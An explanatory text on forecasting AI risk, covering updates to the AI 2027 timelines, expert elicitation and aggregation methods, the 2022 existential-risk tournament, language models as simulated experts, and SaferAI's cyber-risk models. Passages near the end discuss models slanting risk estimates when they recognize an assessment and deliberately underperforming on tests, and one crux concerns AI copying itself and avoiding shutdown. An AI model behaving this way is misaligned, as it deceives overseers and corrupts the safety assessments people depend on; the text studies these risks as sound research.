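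The forecasters later revised their dates in both directions. In December 2025, a new forecasting model moved fully autonomous programming later, to around the early 2030s. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He gave two main reasons. New measurements had persuaded him that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgment, and at his new doubling time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

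In August the forecasters called disagreement over the faster curve one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. They added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue. By then, Lifland was glad he had set his original forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify.

### Grading the story

Dates and figures made *AI 2027* unusually easy to check. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 by dividing actual progress by predicted progress, and found that overall the measured quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, while the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above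 the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company's did in the story.

The overall figure depends on how the grader averages. The project averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 84. The graders preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have dominated a direct average.

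The graders judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, but by a looser standard. In the story, programmers give AI agents instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. The graders did not find this especially common, but they still counted the prediction as right in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously. But they recorded a clear miss on the race between companies, estimating the leader's advantage at zero to two months instead of the predicted three to nine.

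In the August revision, the forecasters raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent and used 75 percent as a working figure. Some of the rise may be because they dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the story had done badly. They also judged the mid-2026 section to be more of a miss, since China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the story describes. Grading by pace is limited because it treats every miss as a delay. A benchmark score that falls short may catch up in a few months, but the Chinese merger may never happen.

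Outsiders who graded *AI 2027* reached different verdicts from much the same facts. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and only about a month late. A reader replied that the forecast was about four months old when those predictions fell due, so a month's delay means progress was 20 to 25 percent slower than predicted. The *AI 2027 Tracker* of April 2026 listed 53 predictions, of which 27 were confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The success rate is 51 percent if all the predictions are counted, 61 percent if the untestable ones are excluded, and 87 percent if the emerging ones are excluded too.

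A forecast that runs a third too fast still compares well with most others from the period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly.

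In November 2026 the forecasters found reality ahead of the story on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI R&D. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, a level the company in the story reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 percent. The story was therefore closer on this point than their later model, though a single measure at a single company is thin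 evidence for preferring stories to models.

The new estimate changed their dates sharply. When they kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for an AI system that could replace a company's entire human research staff became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expected such a system in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, which they thought unlikely to change the main conclusions. Outsiders cannot check the estimate that influenced them most. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

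## Getting probabilities from experts

The hospital managers deciding on a $1 million backup network need to know whether the chance of an attack is above 2 percent. They have no record of such attacks, so they must ask people who understand how these attacks work. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this. Experts' knowledge is mostly qualitative, consisting of cases they remember and reasons why an attack would work or fail. Elicitation gets them to turn this knowledge into a probability with a range. If the managers simply e-mailed ten specialists to ask for a number, each might answer a slightly different question.

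### One session from start to finish

The organizers start by defining the event precisely enough that two people reading the incident report afterwards should be able to agree on whether it happened. For example, they could write, "Before the end of 2027, criminals using an AI system encrypt the patient records of at least one of our hospitals, and the hospital cannot restore them within 72 hours." "A serious AI-assisted attack on a hospital" is too vague, because one expert will count any fraudulent e-mail that a language model wrote and another only an attack that closes the emergency room.

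The next step is to brief the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how the research group SaferAI does this for cyber attacks. SaferAI gives its experts incident reports, similar past cases and base rates, meaning how often such events have happened. Many security specialists rarely work with probabilities, so the briefing also includes forecasting advice and practice questions.

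The experts then make their first estimates privately. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits as well as the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, analysts often stretch the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 percent, and she is 60 percent confident that the true value lies between 10 and 40 percent. To get a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives limits of 5 and 50 percent.

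The experts then compare their reasons. One may have said 10 percent because he assumed that the backups sit on the same network as the records, while a colleague knows that a supplier keeps copies offline. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning. Everyone then revises their estimates in private. The first expert might drop to 4 percent because he learned about the offline copies, or only because the others gave lower numbers. The revised figure is the same in both cases, but in the second the panel agrees more without having learned anything. Finally, the analysts combine the revised estimates.

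All this takes time. SaferAI needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete a single risk model.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The session above follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified form of Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In Delphi the experts do not talk to each other. A facilitator collects their estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary, and repeats this until the estimates settle. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, but the experts cannot ask each other follow-up questions. IDEA allows open discussion and relies on the private second estimate to limit social pressure. Delphi is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives three to four months as the typical time for three rounds.

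Both protocols usually give every expert the same weight. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed that analysts test the experts first. In his classical model, experts answer test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they give three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below.

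The calibration score measures how closely the true answers match these percentages. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest value. Suppose Anna's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, and Ben's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Half the true answers fall outside Ben's ranges, when only a tenth should. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, which is about 0.62 for Anna and 0.00014 for Ben.

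An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower relative to a broad default range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If Ben's information score is 2.4 and Anna's is 1.2, his weight is 0.0003 and hers is 0.74, so his opinion has almost no effect. Calibration dominates the weight because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ by a factor of a few. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score and exclude anyone below it.

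In most studies nobody learns the true values of the quantities the experts were asked about, so researchers validate the method on the test questions. They compute the weights from some of the questions and see how well the weighted panel does on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, using 80 percent of the questions to set the weights. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on the product of the calibration and informativeness scores. The advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted panels about twice as informative. Their calibration score was only about three quarters that of the equally weighted panels, so an analyst who mainly fears being surprised could reasonably choose equal weights. Cooke was also testing his own method, and an earlier test by Robert Clemen on fewer studies had found no clear advantage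 for performance weighting.

The harder problem for AI risk is writing the test questions. "How many American hospitals reported ransomware attacks last year?" has a known answer, but it tests knowledge of past attacks. An expert who does well on it may be no better than anyone else at judging what criminals would do with an AI system that does not exist yet.

### Combining estimates that differ a hundredfold

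Suppose three experts still put the chance of the hospital attack at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent after discussing it. The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 3.7 percent. The geometric mean, the cube root of 0.1 × 1 × 10, is 1 percent. The attack would cost $50 million, so the expected loss is $1.85 million with the arithmetic mean and $500,000 with the geometric mean. The managers should therefore buy the $1 million network if they use the arithmetic mean but not if they use the geometric mean, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

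The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three experts has the correct probability and the managers have no idea which. The highest estimate makes up 90 percent of the sum, so if the most skeptical expert lowers her figure from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, the mean falls only from 3.70 to 3.67 percent.

The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which all three experts are estimating the same quantity and their errors are multiplicative, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The errors of the highest and lowest expert then cancel. But the geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. The same change from 0.1 to 0.001 percent cuts it from 1 to 0.22 percent, and a single answer of zero makes it zero, whatever the other experts answer. It also produces probabilities that don't sum to 100 percent. The experts' probabilities that the attack will not happen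 have a geometric mean of 96.2 percent, which together with the 1 percent makes only 97.2. Analysts correct this by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which here gives a probability of 1.03 percent.

The median, also 1 percent here, ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. This protects against a careless answer but also discards a well-founded warning from a minority. Murray and colleagues effectively use the arithmetic approach. Each run of their simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so an expert who sees high risk at every step keeps full influence on the result. The arithmetic approach seems the better default for decisions about rare and very harmful events, because it doesn't let two confident skeptics cancel a third person's concern. Using it also makes it more important to ask that third person for reasons.

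### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to bring such estimates together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could score forecasts for 2100, so for distant questions FRI rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say.

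AI experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments, with money at stake, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 and 2.13 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low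 estimates of extinction risk from AI, but someone who underestimates how fast AI improves could still be right about that risk.

In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that the deadlock arose because many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other topics to discuss. If he was right, more time on AI alone should have helped.

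### Why the two camps disagreed

FRI tested this in April and May 2023, in a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 skeptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The two groups read, wrote and held video calls about the subject for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

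The skeptics' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, and part of that drop had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Because FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, these medians do not represent experts or forecasters in general. But the study is strong evidence against the idea that the camps disagree because they have not listened to each other.

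Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. For example, someone might put the risk at 25 percent and give a question a 20 percent chance of a "yes". If "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent and "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent, her average estimate afterwards is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25 percent. This average has to match her current estimate, since otherwise she should change her estimate now. The question is more useful the further apart the two possible estimates are. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly as informative as the one in this example.

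One of the best questions for bringing the camps closer together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. They found no question that did much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

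### What the written reasons revealed

Both groups expected AI to become powerful, though the 0.12 and 20 percent figures alone would suggest that the skeptics did not. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88 percent for the concerned group. The groups differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. These outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of the apparent two-hundredfold disagreement was therefore about when harm would occur and which harms the question counted.

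The skeptics also took the risk seriously, so a government would have been wrong to read their low median as advice to do nothing. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most of humanity dying.

The camps' reasons also showed that they had different starting points. The skeptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Readers of FRI's summary disagreed about whether the distrust of long arguments was fair. One said that such arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another noted that the concerned group had described its own position in reverse, as the view that survival requires many things to go right.

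An estimate of extinction risk can depend on which outcome the analyst breaks into steps. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance given the others, its probability is 3 percent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90 percent chance, the probability of extinction is 41 percent. The multiplication is correct in both cases, so the camps need to argue about which description fits the world. They would not learn this from a table of medians.

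Written reasons were just as useful for a much narrower question. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from SaferAI, two groups of security experts estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware if they had an AI system that could solve a given hacking exercise. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a system that could solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. The experts had to judge for themselves how success in an exercise carries over to real malware. The study was too small to prove that this caused the gap, but it suggests that measuring how much AI helps people write malware would do more to close the gap than another round of discussion.

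### Language models in place of experts

A full set of cyber risk models needs thousands of estimates, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well. SaferAI therefore began asking language models to play the experts. Murray and colleagues wrote five detailed profiles, such as a "Red Team Operator" who tests companies' defenses by attacking them, and gave each profile to the same model. The model first analyzed the task, then proposed a plausible range, checked itself for over- and underconfidence, and considered whether its answer was realistic. The analysts took the arithmetic mean of the five answers. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and a human cybersecurity expert looked through all the resulting uplift values for implausible ones.

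Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi process, using another language model as the facilitator. They first tested their panels on known answers by hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 when the other agents' average score was used as the estimate. Without the agents' names, the panels' estimates were little better than noise, so the panels were evidently relying on prior knowledge of the named systems, as a human expert would. However, estimating a missing benchmark score is much easier than judging whether a criminal gang will succeed.

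They also had the panels repeat SaferAI's malware study. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 percentage points, on average, of the human group with the higher estimates, much closer than the two human groups were to each other. Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from the same group and generally gave higher risk estimates. In a second study, on ransomware, the panels matched human medians well for probabilities but less well for counts, such as how many criminals would attempt an attack. The panels' estimates also differed from those of human experts in a repeat of a 2019 study of melting ice sheets. For 2050, with strong warming, both panels estimated a sea level rise of about 65 millimeters, compared with the human experts' 120.

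In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts started with ransom estimates well below the figure for attacks without AI. Their briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Their written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the two to get $165,000, the average over all victims, but the question was about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6 percent of the human median. With human experts, this correction would have required recalling the panel.

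The simulated experts' ranges deserve much less trust than their central estimates. In the benchmark test, the true score fell within those ranges in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Five profiles are also not equivalent to five experts. In the ransomware study, estimates from different profiles on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round and only 0.5 apart after the profiles had seen a summary of each other's views. Estimates from the same profile on different models were 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 apart afterwards. To judge a panel's uncertainty, an analyst should therefore compare models from different developers and look at the first round rather than the last.

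### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put such forecasts on a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes. Four leading models estimate the chance of various catastrophes over periods from six months to the end of the century, and the dashboard shows their unweighted median. On September 10, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01 percent within a year, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are higher than those from FRI's panel of human experts.

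The models also forecast how capable the best AI system would be six months later. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Using models lets the institute ask more conditional questions than a human panel could answer without tiring, and repeat the exercise whenever something important happens.

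For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6 percent is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both of those must have been at least 4.5 percent. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and one was far lower. But all four come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were probably trained on much of the same text, so the agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people.

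FRI's main argument for trusting the models is their forecasting record. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. Earlier claims of this kind had less evidence behind them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that a well-known finding that groups of language models rival human forecasters was based on only 30 questions. But even a good record on questions that resolve soon is weak evidence that forecasts for 2050 will be accurate, whether they come from models or superforecasters.

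### AI systems estimating their own risks

Jackson and colleagues raise two worries about using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are. First, the models that make the estimates have much the same design and training as the ones under assessment, so they may share blind spots. A whole panel of language models could then overlook a way that a language model could help a criminal. Second, the models may come to recognize when they are taking part in a risk assessment and slant their answers. The slant would be hard to see in any single estimate, but it would compound across the steps of a scenario. With eight steps, putting each probability a tenth too low, say 18 percent instead of 20, cuts the estimated risk by more than half.

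Analysts can check the models on questions with known answers, as Lorenz and Fritz did. This helps with honest mistakes but less with deliberate slanting, since a model could hide a danger by slanting its answers only where nobody can check them.

So far, the models' errors have not all understated the risk from AI, as might be expected if the models were biased in AI's favor. In the malware study, Opus 4.1 estimated a higher risk than either human group did, and the models behind the dashboard give higher estimates than FRI's human experts. But when Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with human ones on the same risk model, the simulated experts gave lower estimates of how much an AI system with top scores on hacking exercises would help an attacker. They reasonably pointed out that the benchmark consists only of such exercises. This mixed pattern is some evidence against a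 systematic bias in current models, but it cannot rule one out in later ones.

Human review is another safeguard, and SaferAI ran a small test of it. Before sending 12 probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, the researchers falsified three of them, along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch clearly wrong figures, at least in a field he knows well, but he would be unlikely to object to a small error, such as 18 percent instead of 20.

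Defenders of simulated experts can also point out that human experts are scarce and have interests of their own, since many of those who know AI systems best work for the companies that sell them. For these reasons, Jackson and colleagues would not exclude language models, but they want human experts to oversee the models and more work on validating the models' estimates. They add that policymakers may trust a human panel more even where the models are more accurate. Trusting the human panel more seems reasonable while nobody can check the most important estimates, because officials can at least ask human experts who pays them.

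## Turning a scenario into a quantitative model

An expert can put a probability on one step of an attack, but hospital managers and regulators need to know what such attacks would cost in a year. A risk model connects the two by specifying which quantities to estimate and how to combine them. Murray and colleagues build one in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each into quantities, and estimate those quantities for attackers without AI. Then they choose key risk indicators, measurable things such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how AI with a given score would change each quantity. Finally, they combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity and recomputing the result. The final estimate is in dollars, but every step involves judgments that data alone can't settle.

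### Four factors multiplied together

In SaferAI's models, the yearly loss from one kind of cyber attack is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose 100 gangs each attack twice a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and a success costs the victim $1 million. AI then brings in a few more gangs and makes all of them somewhat faster and better:

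- without AI: 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year
- with AI: 120 × 3 × 0.08 × $1.1 million = $31.7 million a year

The largest single increase is 60 percent, but together the four increases multiply the loss by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.1, or about 3.2.

SaferAI uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to estimate how much each factor contributed to such an increase. In a model that only multiplies, this means comparing the logarithms of the multipliers. Here the success rate accounts for 41 percent of the increase, attempts per gang for 35 percent, the number of gangs for 16 percent and damage per success for 8 percent. The factors that contributed most aren't always the ones a defender should spend money on. Halving the damage per success would halve the loss, even though damage contributed least to the increase.

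### Choosing scenarios and breaking them down

SaferAI chose the scenarios for its cyber models by combining lists of attackers, targets and attack methods, then cutting the roughly 560 combinations to nine, guided by past incidents and four security experts. The analysts kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers more than negligible help. That saves effort, but it means that finding uplift in most of the nine is weak evidence of how common uplift is across cyber crime. Relying on past incidents also favors familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but reply that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total over the next 12 months, an argument that becomes weaker when the models are used to look further ahead.

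The analysts then break each scenario into quantities. They separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts per attacker because AI could attract new criminals or speed up existing ones. They divide the chance of success into steps taken from the 14 broad categories in MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. A step goes into the model only if failing at it would end the attack. In the example above, the 5 percent success rate could come from five steps that each succeed 55 percent of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Raising each step's success rate to just over 60 percent would produce the 8 percent.

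Splitting a scenario into narrow steps makes each step easier to match to a benchmark and shows where an attack is most likely to fail. But each split requires the analyst to name the routes an attacker could take, and the model leaves out any route that nobody named. An expert asked only whether the attacker gets in might have allowed for those routes without listing them.

Modelers must also judge how the routes combine. Suppose a gang has a 30 percent chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and a 20 percent chance by exploiting a software flaw. If it can try both, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44 percent. If it can try only one, for example because a failed attempt would alert the target, and gangs choose each route half the time, the chance is 25 percent. SaferAI uses an OR gate for the first case and what it calls a CHOICE gate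 for the second. Engineers often add a small "leak" probability to an OR gate to cover routes they haven't thought of. SaferAI set this to zero for simplicity, so in its models an unlisted route never succeeds.

Treating steps as pass or fail also loses information. A gang that breaks in clumsily may pass the first step but leave traces that help defenders catch it later. Preparation fits this scoring especially poorly, because an attacker can hardly fail at researching a target but can do it well or badly. The analysts sometimes give such steps a 100 percent success rate and ask experts to include the benefit of good preparation in their estimates for later steps.

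### Baseline, indicators and uplift

SaferAI estimated the baseline from incident reports, government figures and data from security companies, mostly covering the previous two or three years, before AI use was widespread among attackers. This evidence is weakest on failed attacks, which attackers rarely publicize. Victims may hide even successful attacks, so there is little data for calculating a success rate. A security expert reviewed each baseline model, but a reviewer given finished figures may stay close to them.

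An analyst can't express AI's effect as a multiple of the baseline if the baseline is zero. If hobbyists currently never attack uranium plants, for example, the analyst has to estimate the new number of attacks directly. Loss of control is even harder to model, because an AI system can't escape its operators in a world without AI. Murray and colleagues hoped that their method would extend to this risk, but SaferAI has since chosen a more qualitative approach for it. That seems right, because the four-factor formula requires a number of attackers and a record of attempts, and neither exists for loss of control.

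For key risk indicators, the analysts considered red-teaming (in which experts try to make an AI system behave harmfully), studies of people working with and without AI, and incident reports. They settled on benchmarks because these are cheap to run on each new AI system. Most of the two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks they examined failed their criteria, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another language model to grade the answers. They chose two:

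- Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. It measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took.
- BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The AI system must find, exploit or repair them.

The analysts then assigned one benchmark to each quantity and picked five of its tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, experts estimated how likely a gang would be to get through a given step with full access to an AI system that could reliably solve that task but no harder one. The analysts filled in the values between these estimates to form a curve, which gives an estimate for a new AI system once its benchmark score is known.

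The curve assumes that a system able to solve task four can also solve tasks one to three. Real AI systems don't always pass tasks in order, so the analysts have to decide which level a given score represents. Using several benchmarks for one quantity would help when a step requires several skills, but with two benchmarks of five levels each, experts would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five.

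Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which many of the attacks depend on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges this gap. For a phishing step, the experts are in effect using how well a system solves hacking puzzles to guess how well it writes fraudulent e-mail.

### Why Beta distributions, and what the simulation does with them

Experts give a best guess and a range, but the simulation needs a full probability distribution to draw random values from. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*. Its height at a probability *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), and its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

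Suppose an expert's best guess for the gangs' success rate is 5 percent, and she is 90 percent confident that it lies between about 2 and 15 percent. A Beta distribution with *a* = 3 and *b* = 39 fits this well. It peaks at 5 percent, extends further above the peak than below it, and stays between 0 and 100 percent. A symmetrical bell curve of similar width, centered on 5 percent, would put roughly a tenth of its probability on success rates below zero.

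Beta distributions are also easy to update. If 2 of 20 observed attempts succeed, the analyst adds 2 to *a* and 18 to *b*, which raises the average from 7.1 to 8.1 percent. The expert's original opinion carries as much weight as 42 observed attempts. Updating this way requires counts of attempts, which are still rare.

The average of 7.1 percent is higher than the best guess of 5 percent because the curve is lopsided. Experts tend to report the peak of their curve, so an analyst who multiplies best guesses can get the wrong answer. Using the average instead would raise the estimate of the gangs' yearly loss without AI from $10 million to $14.3 million.

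Numbers of gangs and dollar amounts can exceed 1, so the analysts model them with the PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched to cover a wider range. Its average is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. If the damage from a success is most likely $0.5 million but could be from $0.1 million to $3.9 million, the average is $1 million.

Each run of the simulation draws one value from each of a single expert's curves and multiplies them. After thousands of runs, the results show how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how much losses vary by chance from year to year. For example, with 200 attempts a year and a 5 percent success rate, the average is 10 successes, but the actual number would be between 5 and 15 in about nine years out of ten. Murray and colleagues want to support statements such as "there is an X percent chance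 that yearly damage exceeds Y dollars", which would require the simulation to include this random variation too. They mention this extension but leave it out to keep the models simple.

Rare disasters are a larger omission. If one successful attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion, it adds $1 million to the average damage per success and doubles the yearly loss the gangs cause. At 10 successes a year, such an attack would happen about once a century, so experts thinking of typical cases could easily leave it out of their ranges. SaferAI concedes that its method probably underestimates risk when damage follows this pattern, and recommends modeling the extreme cases separately.

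### When the factors move together

In the simulation, the factors are linked only through the choice of expert and the benchmark scores. Otherwise the model treats them as independent, and Jackson and colleagues say that this common assumption is rarely justified. Suppose that with AI, the gangs make either two or four attempts a year, and that either 4 or 12 percent of attempts succeed, with all these values equally likely. The averages are still three attempts and 8 percent. The number of gangs stays at 120 and the damage at $1.1 million. The average loss now depends on how the two uncertain factors are related:

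| How attempts and success rate are related | Average yearly loss | Chance of the worst case ($63 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $31.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Both high or both low | $37.0 million | 1 in 2 |
| One high when the other is low | $26.4 million | None |

If the number of gangs could also be either 80 or 160, and it rises and falls with the other two factors, the average rises to $45.8 million. The factors could well move together, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is usually good at others.

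The steps within an attack have the same problem. Suppose half the gangs are skilled and pass each of five steps 80 percent of the time, while the rest pass each step 30 percent of the time. The average per step is 55 percent, and multiplying that across five steps gives a 5 percent chance of overall success. The true figure is 16.5 percent, almost all of it from the skilled gangs. To account for this, SaferAI asks experts for the chance of passing each step given that the attacker has passed the one before. A gang that has passed the first step is probably skilled, so the right answer for the second is 66 percent, not 55. The method works if experts remember to make this adjustment.

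If testers fail to elicit an AI system's full capabilities, or the system deliberately performs badly on tests, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will the estimates in every risk model that depends on them. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty in the models if analysts included it.

Attackers also respond to profit. In the example, AI raises the average damage per attempt from $50,000 to $88,000. If gangs' earnings and numbers grow in the same proportion, there will be 176 gangs instead of 120, and the yearly loss will be $46 million. If defenders respond by cutting the success rate from 8 to 6 percent, attacking pays less, so only 132 gangs take part and the loss is $26 million. A model with a fixed number of gangs and a fixed defense produces neither outcome.

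SaferAI's researchers accept that these links exist. They could represent correlations with a copula, a formula that ties several distributions together without changing any of them. But experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. Five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45, and bad estimates could do more harm than leaving the links out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, so a model without new defenses is a reasonable start. This seems fair for a one-year forecast, but over several years such a model would probably overstate the loss.

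The reply on correlations is less convincing, because leaving a correlation out has the same effect as estimating it at zero. Even without exact values, analysts can do better by recomputing the loss for a few plausible cases, as in the table above, and reporting how much it changes.

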